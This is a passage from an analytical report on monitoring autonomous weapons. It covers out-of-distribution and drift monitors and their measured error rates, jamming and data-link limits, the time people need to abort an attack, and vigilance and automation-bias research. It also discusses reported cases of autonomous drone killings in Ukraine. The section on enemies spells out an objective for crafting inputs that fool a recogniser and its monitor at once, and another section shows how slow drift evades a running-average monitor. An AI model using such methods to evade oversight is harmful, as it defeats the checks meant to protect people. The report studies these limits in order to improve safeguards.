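A lower h detects changes sooner but causes more false alarms. If the measurements are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and k is 0.5, then an h of 5 gives a false alarm about once in 940 steps on average, and the monitor takes about 10 steps to detect an increase of 1. Lowering h to 4 reduces the delay to about 8 steps, but false alarms then occur about once in 340 steps. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) also treats unfamiliar conditions as a change to detect quickly without too many false alarms. It monitors the errors of software that predicts where a moving object will go, which can be measured because the object's true path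 becomes visible moments later. Software that recognises vehicles offers no comparable stream of errors, because a vehicle's true identity isn't revealed moments later.

When teams don't have true labels, they monitor the model's inputs instead. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) calls a change in the inputs data drift. Snowfall causes this kind of drift, and a test on brightness can detect it. The paper calls a change in the right answer for the same inputs concept drift. This happens if an army starts moving its troops in ordinary civilian vans, and no test on the pictures alone can detect it.

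The crew also can't tell from a drift alarm what to do, because, as Leest and colleagues point out, neither the source of a drift nor its size shows whether anyone needs to intervene. The recogniser may work well despite a large change in brightness but fail on a new camouflage pattern that hardly affects the averages.

### Measured detection and false alarms

Researchers often summarise a monitor's performance as the probability that it gives a bad input a more suspicious score than a good one. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) stresses that a monitor in service has to use a particular threshold. The more useful figures are therefore the share of errors it catches at that threshold and the share of correct answers it wrongly flags.

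For the runway detector, Dario and colleagues combined three monitors. One checked the aircraft's position and attitude, another checked for unusual brightness, saturation, entropy and edges, and the box monitor checked the logits. The detector made an error on 20.2% of the 2,212 synthetic pictures they used. Together the monitors caught 48% of these errors (9.7% of all pictures), but they also rejected 39% of the pictures that the detector had got right (31.1% of all pictures). Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still reject too much for use in safety-critical systems.

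The table compares this with other recent results, converted where necessary to the same two measures. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) used CUSUM to find damaged rotor blades on drones, a mechanical fault rather than a recognition error.

| Test | Errors or unfamiliar inputs caught | Sound inputs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Runway detector, box monitor alone (Dario and colleagues) | 20% | 8% |
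| Runway detector, three monitors (Dario and colleagues) | 48% | 39% |
| Objects missed by a vehicle's LiDAR detector (Yatbaz and colleagues) | 50% | 24% |
| The same monitor at a more sensitive setting | 90% | 64% |
| Unfamiliar photographs, softmax, energy and similar scores (Li and colleagues) | under 40% on average | 5% |
| Drone blade damage, CUSUM (*HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection*) | 80% | 55% |

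These tests use different data and count different things as errors, so their results can't be used to rank the methods. CUSUM did much better on another drone with more obvious propeller damage. In the test shown in the table, the paper's own method caught 80% of the blade damage, with a false-alarm rate of 20.4%. Still, none of the image monitors came close to catching most errors with few false alarms.

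A monitor can become useless when its location changes. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) tested software that looks for abnormal events in surveillance video. When trained on one collection of videos and tested on another, the software did no better than chance. Across all the tests, setting it to catch 90% of the abnormal frames produced a median of about 31,931 false alarms an hour, in video with 36,000 frames an hour.

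Bad weather and sensor faults affect different monitors in different ways. Dario and colleagues added fog, blur, noise and excess brightness to their runway pictures. In the heaviest fog, the monitor that checked the picture's general appearance caught 96% of the errors, but it did so by rejecting about 95% of all pictures. With medium "frosted" blur, the appearance monitor caught only 16% of the errors. The box monitor missed most errors in every condition, and in the heaviest noise it caught only 6%.

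There is little evidence from real operations, even in civilian industry. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 publications that present a monitoring method or tool. Of these, 45 included no formal evaluation, 24 evaluated the method or tool offline or under controlled conditions, and nine evaluated it in a live system.

No armed force or manufacturer appears to have published detection and false-alarm rates for a runtime monitor on a fielded weapon. The nearest public work concerns radar images. *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* (2025) tests ways to reject "confusers", objects that a recogniser could mistake for one of its targets. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) uses simulated and real radar images of military vehicles, with unfamiliar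 inputs that include photographs of ordinary objects and pictures of random noise. These experiments can compare methods, but a weapon is more likely to encounter a civilian truck than random noise, and it must recognise the truck while moving.

### What happens to 10,000 target proposals

Even a monitor much better than those in the table would produce mostly false alarms if errors were rare. Suppose a recogniser proposes 10,000 targets, of which 100 (1%) are wrong. A monitor that catches 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct proposals would raise 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones.

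| | Sensitive setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 90% | 60% |
| Correct proposals wrongly flagged | 5% | 0.5% |
| True alarms | 90 | 60 |
| False alarms | 495 | about 50 |
| Share of alarms that are real | about 15% | about 55% |
| Errors that pass | 10 | 40 |

At the sensitive setting, a crew that checks every alarm will find nothing wrong about 85% of the time, and may take later alarms less seriously. An alarm at the stricter setting is much more credible, but that setting misses four times as many errors. The sensitive setting catches 30 more errors than the stricter one and adds about 445 false alarms, or about 15 for each additional error caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens after an alarm. If the crew takes a few seconds to look again, 15 false alarms seem acceptable for preventing an attack on the wrong object. If every alarm makes the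 weapon abort, the commander loses 495 valid attacks at the sensitive setting and may decide to switch the monitor off.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on how often the recogniser is wrong. If it were used in a new theatre and 20% of its proposals were wrong, the sensitive monitor would give 1,800 true alarms and 400 false ones. About 82% of its alarms would be real, but it would miss 200 errors. This assumes that the monitor works as well in the new theatre as before, which the surveillance results make doubtful.

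With the rates Yatbaz and colleagues measured at their 90% setting, the original 10,000 proposals would produce 90 true alarms and about 6,360 false ones. The comparison is rough because their monitor checks whole frames for missed objects, but it shows how far a monitor with published results can fall short of the assumed rates of 90% and 5%.

### Limits on learning what is unfamiliar

More data and better methods may improve these rates, but a monitor that learns only from familiar examples cannot be guaranteed to work in general. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, study a learner that sees any number of familiar examples and then has to distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. If the two groups overlap, it can't always succeed, since the same picture can belong to either. The paper proves that learning can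 be impossible even when the groups never overlap. Any finite set of training pictures leaves gaps, and the pictures alone don't determine whether an input in a gap is familiar.

Further assumptions make learning possible. If every unfamiliar input lies more than some known distance from all the familiar ones, some method will eventually learn to separate them. If the familiar inputs also fit within a region of known size, engineers can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. Garov and Chaudhuri prove, in a "no free lunch" theorem, that without such restrictions no fixed number of examples is enough for every situation in a rich enough collection.

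*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) also proves impossibility theorems but notes that some of their conditions may not hold in practice. The theorems mean that testing on familiar pictures alone cannot prove that a monitor will catch unfamiliar inputs, though they don't imply that a particular monitor will fail. Such a proof also requires an assumption about how unfamiliar inputs will differ, and that assumption has to be defended.

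### An enemy who wants to look normal

In a war, the enemy can deliberately violate that assumption with adversarial inputs, which are designed to make a model fail, often through changes that a person would hardly notice. Dario and colleagues group these inputs with errors on familiar-looking data, so a check on the picture's general appearance is unlikely to catch them. The researchers assign that job to monitors that examine the model's response.

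An attacker who knows both the recogniser and the monitor can design an input against the two at once. Let x be the original picture and r the change to it. The attacker searches for the r that minimises:

L(x + r) + λ · A(x + r)

L is small when the recogniser gives the label that the attacker wants, A is the monitor's alarm score, and λ sets how much weight the attacker puts on avoiding an alarm. Researchers have studied this weakness for several years. *HALO* (2025), which proposes a more robust detection method, cites one earlier paper titled *Your out-of-distribution detection method is not robust!*

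Doing this on a battlefield is harder than altering an image file. A painted pattern has to work from many angles, in changing light and at different distances. The enemy may also need a copy of the software, or a good imitation. Wreckage can supply clues, and Russian analysts have studied the remains of Hornets, although that doesn't show they recovered a working model. If they did, a pattern designed with it could work against every drone with the same frozen model and monitor. The civilian error rates above would then be a poor guide to performance, because they come from accidents and random corruption rather than deliberate attacks.

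Cheaper deceptions, such as an inflatable launcher, require no knowledge of the software, and a monitor can accept a convincing decoy without malfunctioning. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of target recognition in radar images, lists unfamiliar target types, adversarial changes and electronic jamming among the conditions that such systems should withstand. A second sensor can help because the enemy then has to deceive both. A decoy that looks right to a camera may be too cold to fool a thermal imager, unless the enemy puts a heater in it.

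The enemy can also set off the alarm on purpose. If a monitor reacted to smoke as it did to fog in the heavy-fog test, and each alarm aborted the attack, smoke over a vehicle might stop almost every attack on it. Aborted attacks would be safer for bystanders than wrong identifications, but they would also give commanders a reason to raise the alarm threshold or remove the monitor.

### Limited computing power

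The monitor shares a small computer with the detector and the flight software. At 30 frames a second, they have about 33 milliseconds for each frame. Some monitors need very little of that time. A box monitor, for example, only compares numbers with stored limits. The small network that Yatbaz and colleagues added takes 0.159 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, or about 0.5% of the time available. They found that calculating the summaries of the activations takes up to another millisecond, but they measured that on an RTX 5090, a desktop graphics card that can draw more than 500 watts, so it would take longer on a drone's computer.

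Running several detectors at once may be too much for such a computer, and methods that compare each new input with stored training examples can take up too much memory. Yatbaz and colleagues tested one that stored about 19,500 frames as lists of 3,200 numbers each. At 4 bytes per number, that takes about 250 megabytes, compared with about 10 megabytes for the retrained detector that Ultralytics describes. Engineers can store fewer examples or fewer numbers per example, but the monitor may then catch fewer errors.

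The onboard computer therefore has enough power to run some monitors but not others. The ones it can run still have the error rates in the table, so a faster computer would not solve the main problem.

### When normal keeps moving

Every monitor that compares a model's current behaviour with a record of its normal behaviour works only while that record is valid. If the model is frozen, the record can stay fixed too. When developers retrain the detector, its activations change even for the same picture. The old boxes, class averages and thresholds then no longer describe the network in use, so engineers have to calculate and test new ones. A supplier that can send out a new detector within hours would have to finish this work in the same time.

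A component that learns during operation is harder to monitor because its behaviour keeps changing. If the monitor keeps its original record of normal behaviour, it may raise alarms because the component has improved, and these are hard to distinguish from alarms about real errors. If the monitor updates its record along with the component, it can gradually start to classify bad behaviour as normal.

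A simple example shows how. Suppose the monitor keeps a running average m of some measurement x and moves it a tenth of the way towards each new value:

m_t = m_{t−1} + 0.1 × (x_t − m_{t−1})

A monitor that compares each new value with a running average can miss a slow change. For example, a monitor might track a value x with an average that moves one-tenth of the way toward each new value, and raise an alarm if a new value differs from the previous average by more than 0.5. If x rises by 0.01 at each step, the difference settles at 0.01 ÷ 0.1 = 0.1. After 1,000 steps, x has moved by 10, which is 20 times the alarm limit, without raising an alarm. An enemy who could influence what the component learns from might cause such a change deliberately, for instance by placing decoys that differ slightly more from real vehicles each week.

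Engineers can guard against this by keeping a fixed set of pictures with known answers and running the component on them after every change. If the component mislabels ten buses that it used to recognise, the software can restore the previous version. The test requires spare computing time and storage for the pictures and the old version. It also covers only the situations that somebody thought to include, so it can show that the component has forgotten something, but not that what it has newly learned is right.

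## The data link and the time left to act

A supervisor can use an alarm from an onboard monitor only if it arrives in time to stop the attack. Whether it does depends on the radio link to the weapon and on how fast the weapon is closing on its target.

### What has to travel

The weapon has to report which object its software has selected, where that object is, how the weapon is moving, and any alarm. A supervisor who wants to check the selection independently also needs a picture. The supervisor sends back approvals, changes of target and abort orders. An abort order can fit into a few hundred bits, including a code that proves it didn't come from the enemy. The weapon should confirm receipt, because otherwise the supervisor can't tell whether to send the order again.

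Video takes up nearly all of the link's capacity. If one supervisor is responsible for 20 drones and each sends compressed video at 4 Mbit/s, the link has to carry 80 Mbit/s. If each sends only 10 kbit/s of telemetry, the total is 0.2 Mbit/s, or 400 times less.

With telemetry alone, the supervisor sees 20 symbols on a map, each with a label and a confidence score. They can notice that a drone has left its area or is losing altitude. But they can't check whether a label is wrong, and they can't see people walking past a vehicle that the software has identified correctly.

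One compromise is for a drone to send a single still picture of its chosen target, which at 5 kilobytes would take four seconds over a 10 kbit/s link. Another is for one drone at a time to send video while the other 19 send telemetry, for a total of about 4.2 Mbit/s. A person or the software then has to choose which drone sends the video. If the software sends it only when the recogniser's confidence is low, the supervisor will never see the mistakes the recogniser makes with high confidence.

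### What limits the link

The mathematician Claude Shannon worked out the most that a noisy channel can carry:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, S is the signal strength at the receiver, and N is the noise strength, including any jamming. With a band of 2 MHz and a signal three times as strong as the noise, the limit is 4 Mbit/s, enough for one drone's video.

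Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so the jammer's position matters. Suppose a drone is 10 km from its supervisor and 1 km from an enemy jammer, and all the transmitters have equal power and simple antennas. At the drone, the jammer's signal is 100 times stronger than the supervisor's, and the limit falls to about 0.03 Mbit/s. At the supervisor's antenna, the signals from the drone and the jammer are about equally strong, and the limit is 2 Mbit/s, which still allows lower-quality video. A radio built for such conditions could get a short abort order through to the drone, but a cheap one probably couldn't, so the supervisor might watch a mistaken attack without being able to stop it.

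Most of these links need a clear line between the antennas, so terrain affects their range. Over flat, open ground the maximum distance in kilometres is roughly 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the antennas' heights in metres. With the supervisor's antenna on a 10-metre mast, a drone at 100 metres can stay in contact out to about 54 km, and a drone at 5 metres out to about 22 km. Hills, trees and buildings shorten both distances. A drone usually descends to attack, so the link is often at its worst in the last seconds before it strikes. A second drone flying higher can relay the signal, but it adds some delay and the enemy can shoot it down.

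Over short distances, the signal's travel time adds little to the delay. A radio wave covers 20 km in less than a ten-thousandth of a second, while compressing the video, waiting for a free transmission slot and resending lost data all take far longer. Travel time adds much more when the link uses a geostationary satellite, which orbits about 36,000 km above the equator. A signal takes 0.24 seconds to go up to the satellite and back down, so a picture and the order that answers it take about half a second in total.

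The delay can be much longer underwater. Radio waves fade quickly in seawater, so underwater vehicles mostly communicate by sound, which travels at about 1,500 metres per second. At a distance of 15 km, a message takes 10 seconds each way, and an acoustic link can't carry live video that far. Some torpedoes instead communicate with the submarine through a wire they trail behind them, but the link is lost if the wire breaks.

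Transmitting can also give away the transmitter's position. Two enemy receivers can each measure the direction of a signal, and the transmitter is where lines drawn in those directions cross. An error of one degree moves a line by only about 175 metres at a distance of 10 km. Continuous video gives the enemy far longer to take these bearings than an occasional burst of telemetry. The drone has to transmit for the supervisor to watch, and the supervisor has to transmit to intervene, so both ends of the link are exposed.

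The Cipher Brief reports that an elite Russian drone unit called Rubicon has hunted Ukrainian drone crews well behind the front since 2024. One brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a week, and another lost most of its vehicles, launch sites, antennas and communications equipment. Drones can also find crews by camera, so some of these losses may not have involved radio signals. Ukraine's government responded with a plan to let operators control drones from anywhere in the country, which would protect them but make each link longer.

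### The time condition

A person can stop an attack in progress only if every step, from recognising the target to turning the weapon away, takes less time in total than the weapon needs to arrive:

t(detection) + t(link) + t(noticing) + t(understanding) + t(deciding) + t(return command) + t(abort) < d / v

Here d is the distance at which the software recognises the target, and v is the weapon's speed. If the software recognises a target at 600 metres, a weapon flying at 30 metres per second reaches it in 20 seconds, and one flying at 60 metres per second reaches it in 10. The times in the table are illustrative assumptions, not measurements of a real weapon.

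| Stage | Shortest (seconds) | Longest (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Software confirms the detection and checks it | 0.5 | 1 |
| Link carries the picture or alarm to the supervisor | 0.5 | 1 |
| Supervisor notices | 2 | 3.5 |
| Supervisor understands what is wrong | 4 | 7 |
| Supervisor decides | 2 | 3 |
| Abort order reaches the weapon | 0.5 | 1 |
| Weapon turns away | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 11.5 | 19.5 |

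At 30 metres per second, the supervisor turns the weapon away with 0.5 to 8.5 seconds to spare. At 60 metres per second, the weapon hits the target 1.5 to 9.5 seconds before the supervisor could have turned it away.

Faster electronics would save little time. Even if detection and both directions of the link took no time, the total would still be 10 to 16.5 seconds, and the quickest supervisor would finish at the moment of impact. Recognising the target from further away would help more. At 60 metres per second, the software would need to recognise it at 690 to 1,170 metres. But with the camera from the earlier distance example, a vehicle 3 metres high is 5 pixels tall at 600 metres and less than 3 at 1,170 metres. Recognising it that far away would require either a longer lens, which narrows the weapon's view, or accepting more recognition errors.

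Published figures can replace some of these assumptions. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, wrote in an April 2026 policy paper that people need about 3 seconds to form even a minimal understanding of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving up to about 7 seconds. Using 3 seconds instead of 4 lowers the shortest total to 10.5 seconds, which is still too long for the faster weapon. The group's sources include a laboratory study of how long drivers of automated cars need to understand the traffic around them, and deciding whether a blurred shape is a bus or a launcher may well take longer.

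The Hornet's reported lock-on distance and speed leave about nine seconds of flight time, which is less than any of the totals above. The supervisor has a better chance if they studied the target before the final approach and only have to react to something new, such as a person walking up to it. By the table's figures, the link, noticing, deciding, the return command and the turn then take 7 to 11.5 seconds in total. This estimate assumes that the rest of the monitoring chain works.

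### Fast and slow weapons

Missile defence leaves operators the least time to act. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. The Patriot's software followed rules that engineers had written, so the accident is not evidence about learned components, but an operator monitoring a learned recogniser would have just as little time.

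Waiting is also more dangerous in defence, because the incoming missile keeps approaching. The Cipher Brief argues that in a mass drone attack, requiring approval for every interception could lead to more deaths than letting a supervised system fire within fractions of a second. It adds that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons permits such systems for time-critical defence, especially of installations and vehicles under mass attack.

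Some air defence is slower. A Shahed-type long-range attack drone flies at roughly 50 metres per second, so it arrives about 400 seconds after radar detects it 20 km away. РБК-Украина's *Украинские дроны получили режим "Терминатор"* describes a planned Ukrainian system called ALITA, in which two people would run 64 interceptors and an operator would give the final command to attack. The interceptors would fly at up to 450 km/h and cover their last 600 metres in under five seconds, which is too little time for the operator to reconsider. Against a single Shahed, though, the operator would have minutes to decide before that. If 60 arrived together and the two operators split them evenly, each operator would have about 13 seconds per drone.

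Loitering munitions can give a supervisor more time by circling. The software in the BAE Systems Bofors demonstration searched for about 200 seconds, so a supervisor with a live picture could have studied the objects it ranked and asked for another pass. Once the munition starts its final approach, the supervisor usually has only seconds to act, so the best time to check its choice of target is before then.

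Ground robots and boats give a supervisor longer still. The Cipher Brief reports that in late 2025, remotely controlled Ukrainian ground robots held frontline positions for 45 days, with crews reloading them every 48 hours. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, November 2026) describes an assault by 28 armed robots that Russian drones defeated. A robot moving at 2 metres per second takes five minutes to cover 600 metres, which gives its supervisor plenty of time to watch. If it carries a machine gun, its bullets cover that distance in about a second and nobody can recall them, so the supervisor has to intervene before it fires.

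A torpedo is different because it is itself the projectile. At 25 metres per second, it takes 400 seconds to travel 10 km, while a message sent by sound takes about 7 seconds each way at that distance. The supervisor could send an abort order in time but would have little information to base it on.

### Evidence from Ukraine

Jamming is the usual reason given for putting guidance software on board. Ukrainian military officials told Reuters that AI-guided drones cope better with heavy jamming than manually flown ones, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. If jamming blocks satellite navigation, a drone can find its way by recognising landmarks such as crossroads, as IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* explains. If jamming blocks the control link, the drone can stay locked on the target its operator chose.

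The evidence for both uses is good because officials, developers and several news organisations describe them independently. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) goes further and reports that drones in Ukraine can increasingly choose their own targets when jamming prevents direct control. It makes this claim in one sentence of a news summary and gives no example.

Crews can also avoid jamming by using drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them as they fly. The fibre carries clear video to the crew and orders to the drone, without a radio signal for the enemy to locate. Both armies use these drones openly and in large numbers. For monitoring, fibre is probably the best link a short-range drone can have. But the spool is heavy, the fibre's length limits the drone's range, and the fibre can snag or break. If it breaks, a drone without a backup radio can't receive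 an abort order.

There is much less evidence for the first reported killings by fully autonomous drones. In an interview published by New Scientist on 10 June 2026, the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy described a test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew 3 to 5 km towards the front in about ten minutes. They then switched to what he called "Terminator mode", searching an area and attacking whatever their software recognised as a target. Piloted drones inspected the area afterwards and found several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

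Accounts differ on what happened to the link. Homeland Security News Wire writes that the drones "were cut off" from it, which sounds like jamming. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says the drones cut it themselves. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy saying there was "no connection to the drone at all" and no video. If he is right, the test's planners chose to do without a link and were not forced to by the enemy. The drones averaged only 5 to 8 metres per second on the way, slow enough for a supervisor to follow easily, but there was no video to watch.

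Nobody has independently confirmed the story. Kokhanovskyy was not at the test, no recording of the attacks exists, and the defence ministry did not answer questions about it, according to Інше ТВ's *Українські дрони з ШІ "Термінатор" пройшли випробування* (2026). The later inspection could show that people had died, but not what the software had recognised or whether another weapon had killed them. The many articles about the test all rely on the same interview, so they do not corroborate each other. Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* adds that the defence ministry prohibits full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, and that Kokhanovskyy gave this as the reason nobody had used the technology more widely.

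The Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia that Ruberry reported is better documented. On 6 July 2026, a Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The New York Times, says that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Ukrainian investigators found cameras and small Nvidia computers in the drones' wreckage, but no antennas for contact with an operator. They also found stored terrain images and code that they said listed the kinds of object the software had learned to attack.

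Investigators believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and that its software then looked for propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before reaching the tanks. On this account, the software may have recognised a tank correctly even though the drone killed three people.

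The absence of a link is the best-supported part of the account, because investigators could check for both antennas and radio signals. But a missing antenna doesn't prove that the software chose its own target, since a drone can also fly to fixed coordinates without one. The Nvidia computer doesn't prove it either. According to Litnarovych's *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia’s New AI‑Powered Shahed‑136 Drone*, a Ukrainian specialist in 2025 found the same kind of computer in a Shahed that also had a radio modem for manual control from up to 150 km away. The case for autonomous targeting therefore rests mainly on the code, which only the Ukrainian side has described.

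Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its own, but the photographs showed other drones from these attacks, not the one that killed the three people. It is very likely that nobody could have intervened, and likely that the software picked the final target. The lack of a link also protected the drone because, as dev.ua notes, the defenders had no signal to jam or take over. An attacker who removes the link to prevent jamming cannot monitor the attack.

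### The five-second proposal

In the same April 2026 paper, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that the US Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon makes a lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but the government would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that can't tolerate any delay would be exempt. The group wants human approval to be the default, so that armed forces have to justify removing people from the decision.

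Five seconds is less than the table's minimum for noticing, understanding and deciding, which is 8 seconds, or 7 if understanding takes only the group's minimum of 3. A supervisor could finish in five seconds only if they were already watching the right target, understood it in 3 seconds and decided in 2. The group calls five seconds the lower bound of what is possible and says operators also need training and well-designed displays.

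The paper also argues that when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, an operator can't process the software's recommendation and override it. This seems to undercut the proposed five-second minimum, although the two claims may measure different things, because the ten seconds run from detection to impact and the five cover only the human decision. In the illustrative example, the machine uses 3.5 to 6 seconds of a ten-second attack, which leaves the person 4 to 6.5. The minimum therefore gives people about as much time as they would have in an engagement that the paper considers too short for human control.

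More time wouldn't prevent every error either. After the Tornado accident, the US Army kept its Patriot launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. An officer then ordered launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare them, but the system attacked automatically and hit another friendly aircraft. According to the paper, the officer didn't know or had forgotten that the order would allow an automatic attack.

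The time condition justifies a minimum pause, but not the same one for every weapon. A loitering munition can circle for 30 seconds while somebody looks at the picture, so a five-second minimum would be shorter than necessary. In the fastest defensive systems, even five seconds may be too long, which is why the proposal exempts them. For a drone with no data link, a five-second pause would achieve nothing, because nobody could see the target or send an order.

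A rule based on the time condition could instead require the armed forces to measure how long every stage takes for each weapon, with ordinary crews and under jamming. If the total were longer than the flight time, they could not count the supervisor as a safeguard during the final approach, and a person would have to approve the target before that approach began.

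## What human supervisors notice and how many weapons they can watch

Even with a clear radio link and a slow weapon, a mistaken attack will go ahead if the supervisor doesn't notice the mistake. The example for the time condition allows 2 to 3.5 seconds for noticing, which assumes the supervisor is alert and looking at the right screen. Psychologists have studied how well people do such jobs since the 1940s. Attention declines during long watches. People also accept a machine's answers without enough checking (automation bias), and people who only watch a process tend to lose track of what is happening in it (loss of situation awareness).

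### Attention during long watches

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to investigate why radar operators on British aircraft were missing German submarines, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts. For *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had 25 people watch a blank clock face for two hours each. The pointer moved one small step every second, except for 12 double steps in each half-hour, and they had to report each double step. They missed about 16% of them in the first half-hour and between 26% and 28% in each later half-hour.

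More demanding work can bring on the decline sooner. In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, participants tracked a target in a driving task while responding to some signals and ignoring others. Their performance declined within sessions of about 12 minutes. The decline began at different times on different measures, especially when the signals came quickly.

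Psychologists still disagree about what exactly declines, as Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, show in their review of 75 years of research. Many researchers use signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell a target from a non-target from the readiness to report one. Suppose a supervisor starts a watch by catching 84% of a recogniser's errors and wrongly objecting to 16% of its correct answers. An hour later they catch only 69% of the errors. Invented figures show how different causes could produce the same drop:

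| Supervisor's state | Errors caught | Correct answers wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 84% | 16% |
| More reluctant to object | 69% | 7% |
| Less able to tell errors from correct answers | 69% | 31% |
| Looking away 18% of the time | 69% | 13% |

The theory measures the ability to tell errors from correct answers as d′ = z(H) − z(F). H is the share of errors caught, F is the share of correct answers rejected, and z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. In the table, d′ starts at 2, stays there for the reluctant supervisor and falls to 1 for the less able one. For the supervisor who looks away, it falls to about 1.6, although their eyesight and judgment haven't changed. Klein and Feltmate point out that such inattention is hard to distinguish from a mixture of reluctance and lower ability. The difference matters in practice because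 a sharper picture will not help a supervisor who isn't looking at it.

Rare errors are also harder to catch. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1960s experiment in which people looked for a slightly larger disc in a row of six. As the researchers increased the share of rows with a larger disc from 2% to 36%, people caught a greater proportion of them but also raised more false alarms. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005). Their participants missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

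Those rates give a rough idea of what happens when developers improve a recogniser. If 100 of its 1,000 proposals are wrong, a supervisor who misses 16% of the errors lets 16 through. If only ten are wrong, a supervisor who misses 30% lets three through. The better recogniser leads to fewer mistaken attacks, but the supervisor catches a smaller share of its errors.

### Automation bias

An alert supervisor may still fail to check the software's work. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested this in 1993 with 24 volunteers on a simplified flight simulator. The volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while software watched the engine gauges and corrected faults, and they were supposed to step in when it missed one. Volunteers whose software kept the same reliability throughout caught about 33% of its failures, compared with about 82% for those whose software alternated between high and low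 reliability every ten minutes. The first group seem to have learned from the software's steady performance to stop checking it.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some participants an automated aid that announced events during a simulated flight. Participants with the aid responded correctly to 59% of the events it failed to announce. Those without the aid, who had the same gauges, responded correctly to 97% of them.

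Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency appears mainly when several tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not remove it. In their view, automation bias also affects teams, so adding a second person to the console doesn't guarantee an independent check.

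In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a task closer to target recognition. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Participants could then change their answers in response to advice that the researchers said came from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust its advice slightly. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew the most.

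If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course on AI could make them more inclined to accept its mistakes. The study supports that prediction only weakly, because Horowitz and Kahn surveyed the general public and compared people who already differed in how much they knew about AI. Other differences between those people may explain the curve.

Chatbot users show a similar problem. Defense One (2026) reports that researchers at Wharton, an American business school, found users spending less and less time checking answers, a habit the researchers call "cognitive surrender". For their paper, *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning questions and a chatbot set to give some wrong answers. In one experiment, accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher with the chatbot than without it when the chatbot was right, and about 15 points lower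 when it was wrong.

On those figures, people would do better on average with the chatbot if it were right more than 37.5% of the time, since 25 × 0.375 equals 15 × 0.625. Relying on a good machine is therefore often sensible for someone who only wants more right answers, but it defeats the purpose of a supervisor, whose job is to catch the machine's mistakes.

### Losing track of the situation

Mica Endsley, an American engineer, divides situation awareness into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), she and Kiris had people make navigation decisions for a car journey with different amounts of automated help. When the help failed, those who had relied on full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked without automation. They had perceived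 the facts just as well but understood them less.

Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, studied 12 people who supervised a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes. Altitude, speed, heading and flap position wavered slightly, and every 8 to 92 seconds one of them changed significantly for three seconds. Participants had to notice the change, compare its direction with that of the previous one and say whether the autopilot had followed its rules. They reacted more slowly after longer waits, and they looked around the display less. They gave no answer in about 10% of cases.

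The sample was small and the participants were not pilots. But the task resembles supervising a drone that searches for minutes and then selects a target, because both require a person to remember earlier events to judge the latest one. A supervisor who looks up when an alarm sounds may immediately see which vehicle the drone has selected but not know that it drove out of a hospital gate two minutes earlier.

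### The Patriot shootings of 2003

These problems combined in war when an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003. The aircraft was returning to base, and both crew members died. The British Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings in 2004.

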